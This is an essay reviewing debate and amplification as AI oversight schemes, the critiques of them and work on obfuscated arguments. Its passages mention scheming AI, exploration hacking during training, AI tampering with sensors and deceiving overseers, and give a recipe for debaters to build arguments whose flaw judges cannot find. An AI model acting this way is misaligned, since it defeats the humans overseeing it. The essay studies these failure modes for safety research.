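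The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that the game can lead people astray. Someone thinks of a speculative danger, everyone treats it as a refutation, and the next proposal has to avoid it. After several rounds, the players are considering contorted schemes and have given up on simple ones that might have worked. Turner would rather ask under what conditions an AI would come to model its own feedback process, and he believed that experiments could already help answer this. Demski replied that Builder is free to run such experiments. Turner agreed that this would be productive, and said he was criticizing the game as he had seen people play it.

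They still disagreed about how much the experiments could show. Demski doubted that tests on today's systems reveal much about far more capable ones, and compared relying on them to guessing what lies beyond the next hill by looking only at this side. If Turner is right, some of the problems found with Christiano's method may come from its extreme standard and would rarely affect a real developer.

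### Two discussions of debate

Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) recommends debate to people entering the field because he finds it the easiest scalable oversight scheme to reason about and more papers build on it. He also tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual work is useless until they turn it into code or theorems. Debate gives them something they can implement or prove theorems about.

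In the discussion that followed, one commenter thought it fairly clear that debate could not be the basis of a solution. The commenter argued that debate does not address inner alignment, because nothing guarantees that the debaters are trying to win. The commenter was less sure whether debate could work long enough to help researchers find a better method, but knew of no good argument that it would.

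Even so, this critic saw some value in debate for a newcomer, who would think about it for a while, figure out what it assumes, notice that making those assumptions true is the hard part, and work on that instead. Another participant suggested that one AI could learn to use tools for inspecting neural networks to expose deception in another AI. The critic answered that the tools might enable an AI to expose deception without giving it a reliable reason to do so. Developers could supply that reason only if they already knew how to make an AI do what they want.

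The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since developed a more systematic version of this exercise for debate. In 2025 it announced that its alignment team would sketch safety cases for promising approaches. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team writes out as much of the argument as it can, then tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem in an existing field such as theoretical computer science. A mathematician can then work on the problem without first forming an opinion about debate.

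One reader of the institute's work on debate did not expect debate to succeed, but was glad that it had led to subproblems that would be useful more broadly. This reader regarded theorems about particular versions of debate as the results most tied to it, and distinguished them from attempts to make vague notions precise. One of the researchers agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. The exercise had also led this researcher to think that exploration hacking might make up more of the inner alignment problem than expected. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain behaviors during training so that training cannot reinforce them.

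That is only one person's account of a change of opinion, and the new opinion may be wrong. But it is the kind of benefit claimed for deconfusion, because the researcher came away with a different view of a problem that also arises for models trained without debate.

### Whether the details of the game are necessary

The critic in the career discussion also drew a conclusion that is awkward for this defense. If the lesson of debate is that its assumptions are the hard part, people can learn it without studying the rules, by noticing that they don't address the basic difficulty. The critic expected that any research able to predict when debate would become dangerous would soon stop being about the specifics of debate.

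This seems right about inner alignment. Debate assumes that training produces debaters who try to win, and other schemes that train by reward need a similar assumption. The assumption is obvious from a one-sentence description of debate, and years of work on debate's rules would not make it clearer.

Other assumptions are harder to notice without working through a scheme's details. The prime-counting game works only if Bob can always tell which half of the range contains Alice's error. Someone who thinks of debate as two AI systems arguing before a judge has no reason to ask whether he can. The question comes up because the rules require Bob to choose a half. Similarly, in the round on amplification, the problem with learning appeared only after Breaker asked where the copies' knowledge came from.

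In a discussion collected in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, Joe Collman, an alignment researcher who is skeptical of debate, suggested that researchers put more effort into finding and understanding the most important ways debate could fail. He had also said he knew of no research likely to reveal when debate would fail catastrophically.

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. He thought debate would probably be good enough to control a scheming AI slightly smarter than people, as long as no single mistake was catastrophic and the AI could not deliberately avoid exploring good strategies. Under those conditions, even a schemer would have to argue as convincingly as it could on most questions, because training would remove any other behavior. Roger proposed testing this by training AI systems to sabotage research in fields similar to alignment and seeing whether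 debate stopped them. His argument depends on how debate rewards its players, so the details of the scheme helped turn a general worry into testable conditions.

The reply to the critic is therefore that some assumptions become visible only in a detailed proposal, though that proposal doesn't have to be debate. The reader of the UK institute's work remarked that one could instead start by asking what would make training on human feedback work, and Christiano's own series of proposals began with that question. Debate has practical advantages as a starting point because many people have already studied it and complexity theory lets them prove that a particular set of rules fails. These advantages matter because the method depends on stating a scheme precisely enough to break it, but another scheme might come to share them.

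Demski advises Breaker to look for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. This is close to a requirement for research that nobody will deploy, because its lessons have to apply to other schemes. Once each new version of debate fails because of a known assumption, researchers would learn more by studying that assumption directly, as the critic recommended.

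## The case that this research is too indirect or misleading

A researcher can become less confused about how to supervise AI systems without making any of them safer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later worked on debate at Google DeepMind, gave a general reason to expect this in a 2020 discussion with Demski. He was arguing about MIRI's research, but his argument applies to any theory meant to help people build something.

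### How far an imprecise theory reaches

Shah starts from the way people build complicated things in layers, each of which lets them ignore details of the layers below. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume that the computer will add the two numbers. In C, the programmer has to remember that a very large sum may not fit in the space set aside for it, but can still ignore how the machine adds individual bits. Programmers can stack many such layers because each one almost always does what it should. Search engines depend on logic gates, but it would be very hard to explain a search engine in terms of gates alone.

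Shah doubts that people can build several layers of reasoning on an imprecise theory, though they can use it to reach conclusions one step away. Doctors who know about evolution, for example, can work out that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Conclusions further away are unreliable. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, and the steps fail independently, then three steps all hold only about half the time. Similarly, Rice and Manheim define a precise theory as one that works across two or more levels of abstraction, and an imprecise theory as one that works across at most one.

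As Shah understood it, MIRI hoped to develop a theory that would change how people do machine learning, which would then lead to safe advanced AI. He thought this was too many steps for a theory that would probably always be imprecise, though he said he wasn't very confident in this view.

Another participant gave examples of vague theories that had helped people build things. Management advice makes companies in developing countries more productive, and theories of individual liberty guided the design of the United States government. Shah accepted both examples but counted them as one step from theory to result. The same participant noted that a computer keeps working when a few transistors fail, because the layers above allow for some failures, and suggested that a theory with margins of error might support further layers in the same way. Shah agreed in principle but would have been surprised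 to see useful margins for a theory of rationality. Existing theories of how deep learning generalizes mostly don't have them.

Demski replied that security experts rarely have an exact model of the attacker. They become confident by finding an argument that rests on few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that these assumptions must be about the system people actually build, and that they are hard even to state with a theory far removed from that system. He conceded that theory looks better if people have to get everything right the first time, since they then can't gather as much evidence by testing.

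The discussion was about an essay in which Ngo criticized the idea that there is a simple theory of rationality to find. He has since moved close to that view. In the comments on the first part of his 2026 retrospective, *What just happened?*, someone objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. He argued that a subject nobody understands looks messy whether or not it is, but granted that some fields have stayed messy. Another commenter, whom an early agent foundations paper credits with its main result, saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems people are developing now.

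Shah's argument is much less of a problem for debate and amplification. He was optimistic about conceptual research on machine learning safety, though he considered it as imprecise as MIRI's. That research is about the kind of system people already train, so one step may be enough to get from the research to those systems.

If nobody deploys debate, some lessons from debate research will be easier to use than others. A finding about what fools human judges applies directly to any company that trains its models on human ratings. To apply a theorem that honest debaters win, somebody first has to defend the claim that the formal model matches real systems, and then explain why the theorem matters for a model that never debates.

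### Theory, experiment and credit

In 2022 Cotra predicted that experiments would contribute most of the technical progress still needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, whether measured by hours spent or by credit deserved. She was skeptical of most of the alignment theory she had seen. Her main exception was ARC's, and she disclosed that Christiano is her husband.

The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* reaches a similar view from the history of deep learning, where nearly all progress has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions." For this reason, it is skeptical of Christiano's more recent mathematical research. But it counts iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge among his useful conceptual contributions, so someone can expect experiments to solve alignment and still think amplification clarified something.

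Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed with Cotra. He thought the main result of the previous five years of empirical alignment research had been more capable AI, with roughly no progress on alignment. He also didn't understand how she could be unexcited about theory when theorists had established that there was a problem. She presumably considered alignment a global priority because of arguments like those in *Superintelligence*.

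Cotra answered that stating a problem is different from trying to solve it. She thought the orthogonality thesis, which says that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, was far more valuable than logical induction. She gave the people who first raised the alarm much credit, but compared their share to that of a company's founders, who tend to own about 10% of it once it has grown large.

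Debate and amplification began as attempts to solve the problem, which is the kind of theory Cotra values less. If nobody deploys them, they leave only a better statement of the problem, which is closer to what she values more. But the lessons of debate probably deserve less credit than the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis helped persuade people that there was a problem, while these lessons mostly refine one that debate researchers already accept.

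Habryka also said that he hadn't gotten much out of Irving's research. One reply was that papers on such methods aren't meant to enlighten readers like him. Researchers who train AI systems to criticize one another are building skills and tools so that laboratories can later catch errors that ordinary human feedback would miss. The early steps can be valuable even if they are boring and don't change anyone's view of the problem. This is a reasonable defense of the experiments, but it relies on somebody eventually using the method, so it doesn't help justify them as deconfusion.

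### Looking where the light is

Wentworth, who wants a theory of agents comparable to statistical mechanics, thinks most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he retells the joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers who each spend a few months on a problem. One studies eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, realizes that she has no way to make progress, and leaves to work on governance. The other studies debate, produces some small results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. His results are visible, even though nobody can easily measure whether they make humanity more likely to survive. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people who stay will be working on easy problems, whether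 or not those problems matter. Wentworth admits that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes that they mostly aren't and refers readers to other essays for the arguments.

He also thinks people avoid hard problems before they have looked at them properly. Another of his imaginary researchers notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She makes excuses for this later, perhaps by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty or by saying that future AI systems will deal with it. Christiano's Builder may also add assumptions, but must state them openly.

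The story about the newcomers is less damaging to the case for deconfusion than it first appears. The one who left had gained a much better understanding of the problem, which is the benefit claimed for deconfusion. And trying to repair schemes like amplification, which he could at least write down, led Christiano to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, a difficulty that Wentworth considers central.

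One critic found Wentworth massively overconfident about both topics. The critic argued that nobody has proved that debate must fail, and that even a proof might leave room for a partial solution. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is hard in general, but restricted versions may still have fast algorithms. The critic thought that giving up on debate at the first theoretical objection would itself be a kind of flinching. If Akbir Khan and colleagues had considered debate unsolvable, they would never have run their 2024 experiments with language models, in which more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers.

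More recently, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that debate improved on its baselines when the judge was above a certain ability level. Irving and Askell had suspected something similar on intuition alone, so researchers did learn something by continuing to experiment.

Wentworth could accept all of this, because the debate researcher in his story gets results too. His complaint is that the results don't concern the problem most likely to decide whether humanity survives. People disagree a great deal about what that problem is, and more experiments won't settle his complaint while they do. Unlike Wentworth, a researcher who had studied the inner workings of DeepMind's AlphaZero ranked debate above eliciting latent knowledge. The researcher called debate one of the most fruitful conceptual ideas in the field and said that attempts to solve eliciting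 latent knowledge had often reinvented existing methods. Even an organizer of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised for attracting people who could make progress on hard problems, called research on debate "vitally important." One reviewer of Wentworth's essay thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on.

Ngo makes a different objection, which doesn't depend on knowing which problem is hardest. He was once a supporter and published *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). In the second part of *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that the theoretical merits of debate and amplification had almost nothing to do with the engineering that Christiano, Irving and others did. They worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the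 kind they prefer. They justified it as a first step toward better methods of oversight. RLHF contributed to ChatGPT, which brought enormous investment into AI, but Ngo writes that the next step more or less never came. He expects future work on scalable oversight to be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to supervise much stronger ones reliably.

Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without RLHF. Ngo finds this hard to believe, because OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than a hundred times larger.

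If Ngo is right that the engineering had little to do with the theory, the theory may still have clarified something, but it also gave safety researchers a reason to do work that made AI more capable. A theory can have this effect even if nobody ever uses the scheme it describes.

### The dispute over false reassurance

Collman raised a related worry in 2024, after Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported experiments in which weak language models judged debates between stronger ones. He asked Shah why research like this should make anyone safer. He thought the first approach it produced that seemed to work would probably fail catastrophically. He declined to discuss the paper in detail because he feared that helping to fix its smaller flaws would remove useful warning signs.

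Collman worried about risk compensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and debate lowers it by two percentage points. A laboratory believes debate has lowered it by ten points, so it releases a more powerful model sooner, which adds five points. The chance is now 23%, even though debate helped somewhat and nobody acted in bad faith.

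Shah replied that Collman's argument would count against any alignment work. Some dangerous failures will always remain, so one could always argue for leaving problems unsolved to keep people alarmed. He hadn't looked into the history, but he bet that the people who decided to put seat belts in cars hadn't spent much time worrying about risk compensation. Safety work in many other fields has mostly ignored the issue and still reduced the danger. Shah said Collman's reasoning proved too much if it implied that most of this work had done harm.

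Collman agreed that safety work in other fields had usually helped, and he didn't claim that seat belts had been a mistake. But he was thinking more about car designers and regulators, who might make different decisions once seat belts exist, than about drivers who speed up. He also thought AI was too different for the comparison to be very useful. People usually assume that anyone who can build something understands it, but developers can build AI without understanding it. Car makers can also learn from crashes and correct their estimates of the danger, whereas one failure of a very powerful AI might be impossible to recover from.

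He therefore expected people to overlook some dangers of AI and exaggerate others, and he didn't think the errors would balance out: "being over-cautious around fire doesn't stop us from drowning." Researchers tend to fix the dangers they have noticed. Their success may then reduce people's fear much more than it reduces the danger.

Shah didn't see why any of this would make the effect large. If feeling safer makes people bolder, feeling less safe should make them more careful. Yet he thought companies would keep improving their systems at almost the same speed if all work on building safe AI stopped today. He also distinguished risk compensation from opportunity cost, where a weak safety measure reduces the will to adopt a stronger one. How much that matters depends partly on whether anyone could get the stronger measure adopted. He put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research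 below 5%, and thought he should probably say below 1%.

Collman didn't find those numbers foolish, and he agreed that fear wouldn't slow down the most reckless companies. But he expected disaster in any world where such companies could carry on unchecked, so he was mainly interested in worlds where people coordinate well enough to stop them. In those worlds, careful and well-informed people would make the important decisions, and he thought debate was the sort of method that might wrongly convince them.

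By then their disagreement was no longer mainly about debate. Shah said that if he believed humanity was doomed without huge amounts of coordination, whatever technical researchers did, he too would think debate research did more harm than good, because it would weaken the will to coordinate. But he didn't believe that humanity was in that position. Collman said he would be keen on most hands-on approaches, including debate, if humanity had 25 years to get things right. In a later comment he guessed that most technical AI safety work does more harm than good in expectation. So Shah had been right that the argument applies to far more than debate, but this counts against the argument only if the wider conclusion is false. The seat belt example doesn't settle whether it is, since neither of them cited evidence of how designers or regulators had responded.

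Progress on alignment can make experts less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher, quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. Both changes followed progress on alignment in general, and both men may be right. They would be falsely reassured only if the danger had fallen by less than their estimates of it, and nobody can measure the danger.

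When Shah asked which alignment work he did favor, Collman pointed to ARC's theoretical research and to guaranteed safe AI, which aims to prove that a system meets a formal safety specification. He didn't expect these proofs to succeed in practice, but he expected people who tried to write the specification to discover how far they were from a solution. He thought that "finding a thousand ways not to build an AI" was part of a good process. He worried that researchers working on scalable oversight would find and fix shallower problems and end up with systems that only seemed safe.

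Shah found this preference hard to understand, because debate can itself serve as a specification in the guaranteed safe AI framework. He added that the strictest level of specification looked impossible even in theory. Collman replied that he cared only about the strictest levels, because work on them would show how hard the problem was and those levels would give regulators something definite to point to.

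Although he thought debate research was probably harmful overall, he still wanted researchers to look for debate's worst failures. He doubted that it was useful to show that some version of debate scored higher on a benchmark. But if many researchers looked for a principled reason to trust debate and couldn't find one, he thought that would be useful too, at least to them. This is close to the deconfusion argument.

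### If the confusions were real

If studying debate and amplification has removed real confusions, Shah's point about indirection would matter little for lessons about human judges or the models people train today. It would still count against theorems that need several bridge claims before anyone can use them. Wentworth could still object that the confusions were minor and that the same researchers could have cleared up something more important.

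This research might even increase the risk that worries Collman. He thinks the risk is highest when people believe they understand more than they do, and a real insight into one part of a problem can encourage that belief. People tend to notice and describe the parts they already understand, so those parts get most of the attention. Collman fears that researchers will target a concrete problem and fix it without addressing the underlying cause. They could correctly understand every problem they fixed and still be too confident about the whole.

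Collman expected that if officials saw several laboratories' safety teams pursuing the same approach, they would assume that experts considered it adequate, so he wanted researchers who saw their approach as merely the best available to say so loudly. Officials could make this assumption about debate even if nobody deployed it.

Whether a clarification reassures people also depends on its content. If researchers discover that debate can fail in a way nobody had noticed, people should become more worried about relying on it, which is the kind of result Collman hoped for. The discovery would create false reassurance only if somebody then changed the rules to prevent that one failure and assumed the new version was safe.

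## Obfuscated arguments: a hope that research overturned

In 2018 the designers of debate hoped that a judge could trust an argument far too long to read, because the debaters would lead the judge to its weakest step. Experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020 suggested that good debaters often can't find that step, even when both know it exists. This is the clearest case of research on debate changing researchers' minds about something that matters beyond debate.

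### What the theory promised

The hope came from complexity theory, which sorts questions by how much computing they take. It counts a task as feasible if the work grows like a fixed power of the question's size n, such as n³. Work that grows like 2ⁿ soon becomes impractical. For n = 100, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer with feasible work. NP contains those for which a program can check a supplied proof of "yes" with feasible work.

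Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a program of this kind. Alone, it can settle questions in P. If an AI system gives it proofs to check, it can settle questions in NP. If two debaters take turns and both play perfectly, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class that a program can answer with a feasible amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

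The reason is the halving trick from the prime-counting game. Suppose a program with little memory runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and Alice says what its memory contains halfway through and at the end. If Bob always picks the half that contains an error, then after 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A program with little memory can go through only a limited number of states before it repeats itself, so a feasible number of halvings is always enough.

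Barnes and Christiano later extended the result to NEXP, which theorists believe is larger still. A "yes" answer to a question in NEXP has a proof, but it may be exponentially long. In an ordinary debate about such a proof, Alice could cheat by making up each line when Bob asks about it, to fit whatever they are discussing. Barnes and Christiano prevented this with a rule called cross-examination, which lets Bob question a saved copy of Alice that doesn't know what has been said since. The copy's answers have to fit one fixed proof, and if that proof is wrong, Bob can show the judge where.

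Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* that these results suggested training could reward the right answer whenever there was an argument for it with steps a person could each understand, even if the whole argument was exponentially long.

Both proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. In practice, a trained model might reason about a problem in compact ways that would take an enormous number of steps to spell out for a person. The researchers' more modest hope was that such a model could identify which part of an opponent's argument was wrong and spell out only that part.

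### The experiments with people

To test debate without waiting for better AI, the OpenAI team had people argue about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The problems included ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. Many of the first judges, recruited online, were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be about problems they couldn't solve alone.

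Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the team changed the rules after each one. At first, these debaters steered the conversation away from their weak points. The team therefore made both sides state explicit claims and objections, focused the next round on one disputed claim, and let the last round decide the winner. Dishonest debaters could also make several true claims that together gave a false impression, so the team let the honest side dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

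Some claims, such as "the King of France is bald" when France has no king, had no clear truth value, so the team asked which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true. The team introduced cross-examination because dishonest debaters used vague words early on and chose a convenient meaning later. A teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions, since nobody can save an earlier copy of a person. A dishonest debater could also keep the debate going forever by returning to the same question, so the team deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic.

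Uncertain claims needed a different scoring rule. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. Such claims turn out to be true about 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater looks slightly better, so a rule that counts only wins rewards exaggeration. The team instead scored how much evidence each outcome gave for one debater's numbers over the other's. With a logarithmic score, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points each time a claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time one is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 2 points and loses more than 10.

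Another rule let a debater say that two claims could not both be true without having to say which was false. The honest debater could then accurately report that an argument contained a flaw somewhere. But the debate still had to continue with one of the claims, and the honest debater often had no idea which to choose.

### How to build an argument whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can find, though both know it exists. They also gave a recipe for making such arguments.

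Alice starts with the answer she has to defend. She looks for a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help her case if she can assume it. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends these new claims in the same way. After many repetitions, either she is defending something true or she has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily support a false answer.

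The recipe is exact in formal logic. Suppose that F is false and Alice has to defend it. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, with a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

A

If A, then F

If both claims were true, F would follow. But the second is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. So exactly one claim is false, and Bob cannot tell which.

Alice can now split each claim again with a new statement that nobody can settle. To defend a claim A, she picks such a statement B and claims both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. She now has four claims, and still only one is false. After twenty rounds of splitting, she has 1,048,576 claims, of which one is false.

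Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large secret primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. Alice claims that it is anyway, so she picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which, because Alice chose X so that he would think each about equally likely to be false. If Bob could reliably choose the false claim, he could repeat the choice about a thousand times and find the secret primes, which would break a widely used kind of encryption.

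Bob can offer the judge an honest proof that the quick test is reliable. Alice replies that his proof must contain a mistake, though she can't say where. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains an error that nobody can find.

In this case Bob might still persuade the judge. Checking a proof about a test is much easier than finding the factors of a huge number, so if nobody can find a mistake in his proof, there probably isn't one. Barnes and Christiano therefore expected debate to cope with RSA-2048. They were more worried about the physics questions, where they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones.

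The researchers considered two ways to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. The first was to check whether an argument follows the reasoning that led the debater to the answer. An obfuscated argument doesn't, but often an honest one doesn't either, because an expert may see the answer immediately from long experience and then have to build a much longer argument for someone without it. The second was to check whether an argument is long and one error anywhere can ruin it. This is true of obfuscated arguments, but it was also true of the honest arguments about physics. Two of these already contained around 30 claims when the researchers had written out less than half of each. In places the debaters disagreed only about whether a claim was certain or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

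A reader asked whether the team had shown the dishonest arguments to other physicists to see if they could find the flaws. Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. The claim that such arguments are easy to make and hard to detect therefore rests mostly on a small group's experience with one kind of question. A stronger honest debater might have done better, as Barnes later suggested.

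### Why random checks don't help

If Bob can't say where the flaw is, the judge can check steps at random. Whether this works depends on how many flaws the argument needs to reach a false conclusion.

Suppose an argument has a million steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 1,000 random steps has a 0.1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950,000. Suppose instead that the argument is robust, so that its conclusion can be false only if at least 5% of the steps are wrong. If the conclusion is false, each random check has at least a 5% chance of finding an error, and the chance of finding none in 60 checks is at most 0.95⁶⁰, which is less than 5%. So 60 checks are enough to catch a false conclusion about 95% of the time, regardless of the argument's length.

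If one mistake can ruin an argument, somebody has to check nearly every step. But if there is enough computing power to do that, the debate is unnecessary, because both sides can write out their complete arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read them.

This is why Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with feasible computing power can establish only what lies in the class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin writes down one proof of feasible length, and Arthur, who may use random numbers, checks it. MA is similar to NP and, as far as theorists can tell, far smaller than PSPACE or NEXP. One reader suggested that the debaters write out their full arguments first and then quote each other's weak passages. Barnes thought this was close to how people would run debate in practice, but it would still reach only MA, because the debaters can write out only arguments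 of feasible length.

They admitted that being limited to MA may sound like an academic complaint. But they thought experts are often justified in being 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write a step-by-step argument that shows a layperson this confidence is justified. Many important decisions depend on such knowledge.

Amplification has the same difficulty. Barnes explained that its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is splitting a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. The finished tree of answers may look the same whether the split was good or bad, and people can't always tell which it was without checking the whole tree. The problem can therefore arise whenever people rely on a large piece of reasoning after checking a small part of it, even without two opponents.

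### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced the first new protocol designed for debaters with limited computing power. The paper sets two requirements. The honest debater should need little more computing than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent who uses far more. The number of human judgments should stay the same however much computing the problem takes.

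Suppose Alice has to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Her instructions specify which studies to include, and some steps need human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice writes out every step and, where human judgment is needed, predicts what a person would say. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgment, and Alice wins if the step is correct.

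Bob can do this with limited computing power because Alice has written down all her work, so he only has to repeat it until he reaches a step that doesn't follow. The paper also has a theorem for the case where people answer the same question differently on different occasions, which its authors formalized in Lean.

The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up the feature that made debate so promising, which is that a debater doesn't have to write out a complete explanation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this research, shows how much longer this can make an argument. Suppose Alice, an AI, can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, but each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. A complete explanation has a million steps. If Alice wrote out her own 1,000 steps and then explained only the one that Bob disputed, she would write just 2,000. But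 this shortcut brings back the obfuscation problem, because some of her steps may be claims that neither debater can check, and then Bob doesn't know which one to dispute.

The post considers letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In a debate like the one about RSA-2048, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors lie. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she pretends to know. This fails for problems where nobody can create a puzzle together with its solution, such as some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input unpredictably. The copy of Alice could also admit that it doesn't know, and the researchers had no good way to show that this was relevant to the original question.

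### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with the claim she picked, and a human judges the last claim. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, provided she was right about the direction.

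Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one part is false and each is equally likely to be it, so he gives each part a 90% chance of being true while denying the claim as a whole. To gain, Alice has to find a serious mistake in these estimates. She will probably pick a true part, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that part the same way in the next round, he will probably be off by about one. Bob lost under the old rules when neither debater could find the flaw, but under the new rules Alice loses.

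However, a dishonest Bob could use the same trick against an honest Alice. If her argument has 100 steps, all true and all necessary, he can say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. His probability for each step is off by only one percentage point, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion, and Alice can gain very little by correcting him.

The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. Suppose no estimate for a single part is wrong by more than ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the resulting error about the conclusion never exceeds ρ × ε. An argument with 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100.

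A drug that two thirds of studies support is a better case. To overturn the majority, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, would have to be wrong. If Bob denies the conclusion, he must give the favorable studies, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong. Alice can pick a study where he is off by that much. Here ρ = 4, regardless of the number of studies.

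The main theorem has two parts, which computer scientists call completeness and soundness. Completeness means that true answers the debaters know can win. Let d be the number of times Alice splits a claim. If her argument is ρ-stable and she knows the answer to every part of it, her expected score is at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does and however much computing he has. Soundness means that false answers do not win. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob, with not too much more computing power than she has, who keeps her average score below

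(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small error that Bob can shrink by computing more. Apart from that error, an Alice who lies on 30% of questions can earn at most 70% of what an honest Alice can. Training that rewards a high score should then push her toward honesty.

Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true answer but doesn't make it more likely to accept a false one. But the computation Bob needs grows very fast with the number of parts in each split. One factor in the bound is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that consults the correct answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't show that training will find him.

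The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and joined the three original authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

### What Barnes thought the theorem showed

When the 2025 paper appeared, Barnes praised the technical work. She said it was a big accomplishment to put the problem in a form that made it possible to prove meaningful things about it. But she didn't think the paper should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that split up questions, and she found the title a bit misleading.

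Another researcher asked why, arguing that the theorem showed Bob could resist obfuscated arguments and left only a problem with completeness. The researcher thought this should change Barnes's mind unless she already believed it, and should certainly change the minds of most people who had worried about obfuscated arguments. The researcher also wondered whether she thought Bob's strategy still required too much computation to matter in practice.

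Barnes replied that she had always considered obfuscated arguments a completeness problem. Anyone can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is achieving it without rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

The 2020 post supports her account of the problem. It begins its case by saying that the researchers can't see how to distinguish obfuscated arguments from a certain class of honest ones. The 2025 paper doesn't claim to distinguish them either, and states that the protocol must reject unstable arguments, whether true or false. The two sides therefore agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about how useful a judge is if it is never fooled and has to reject many correct answers.

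That depends on how often an AI's knowledge can be put into a stable argument. Barnes thought it plausible that it usually can, and that the honest debaters in her experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought that, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know, her recipe might not work for every false claim. But she mentioned a counterexample from Christiano. A model that learned to translate a language only by reading a great deal of text in it may translate correctly without having a compact argument that a particular translation is right.

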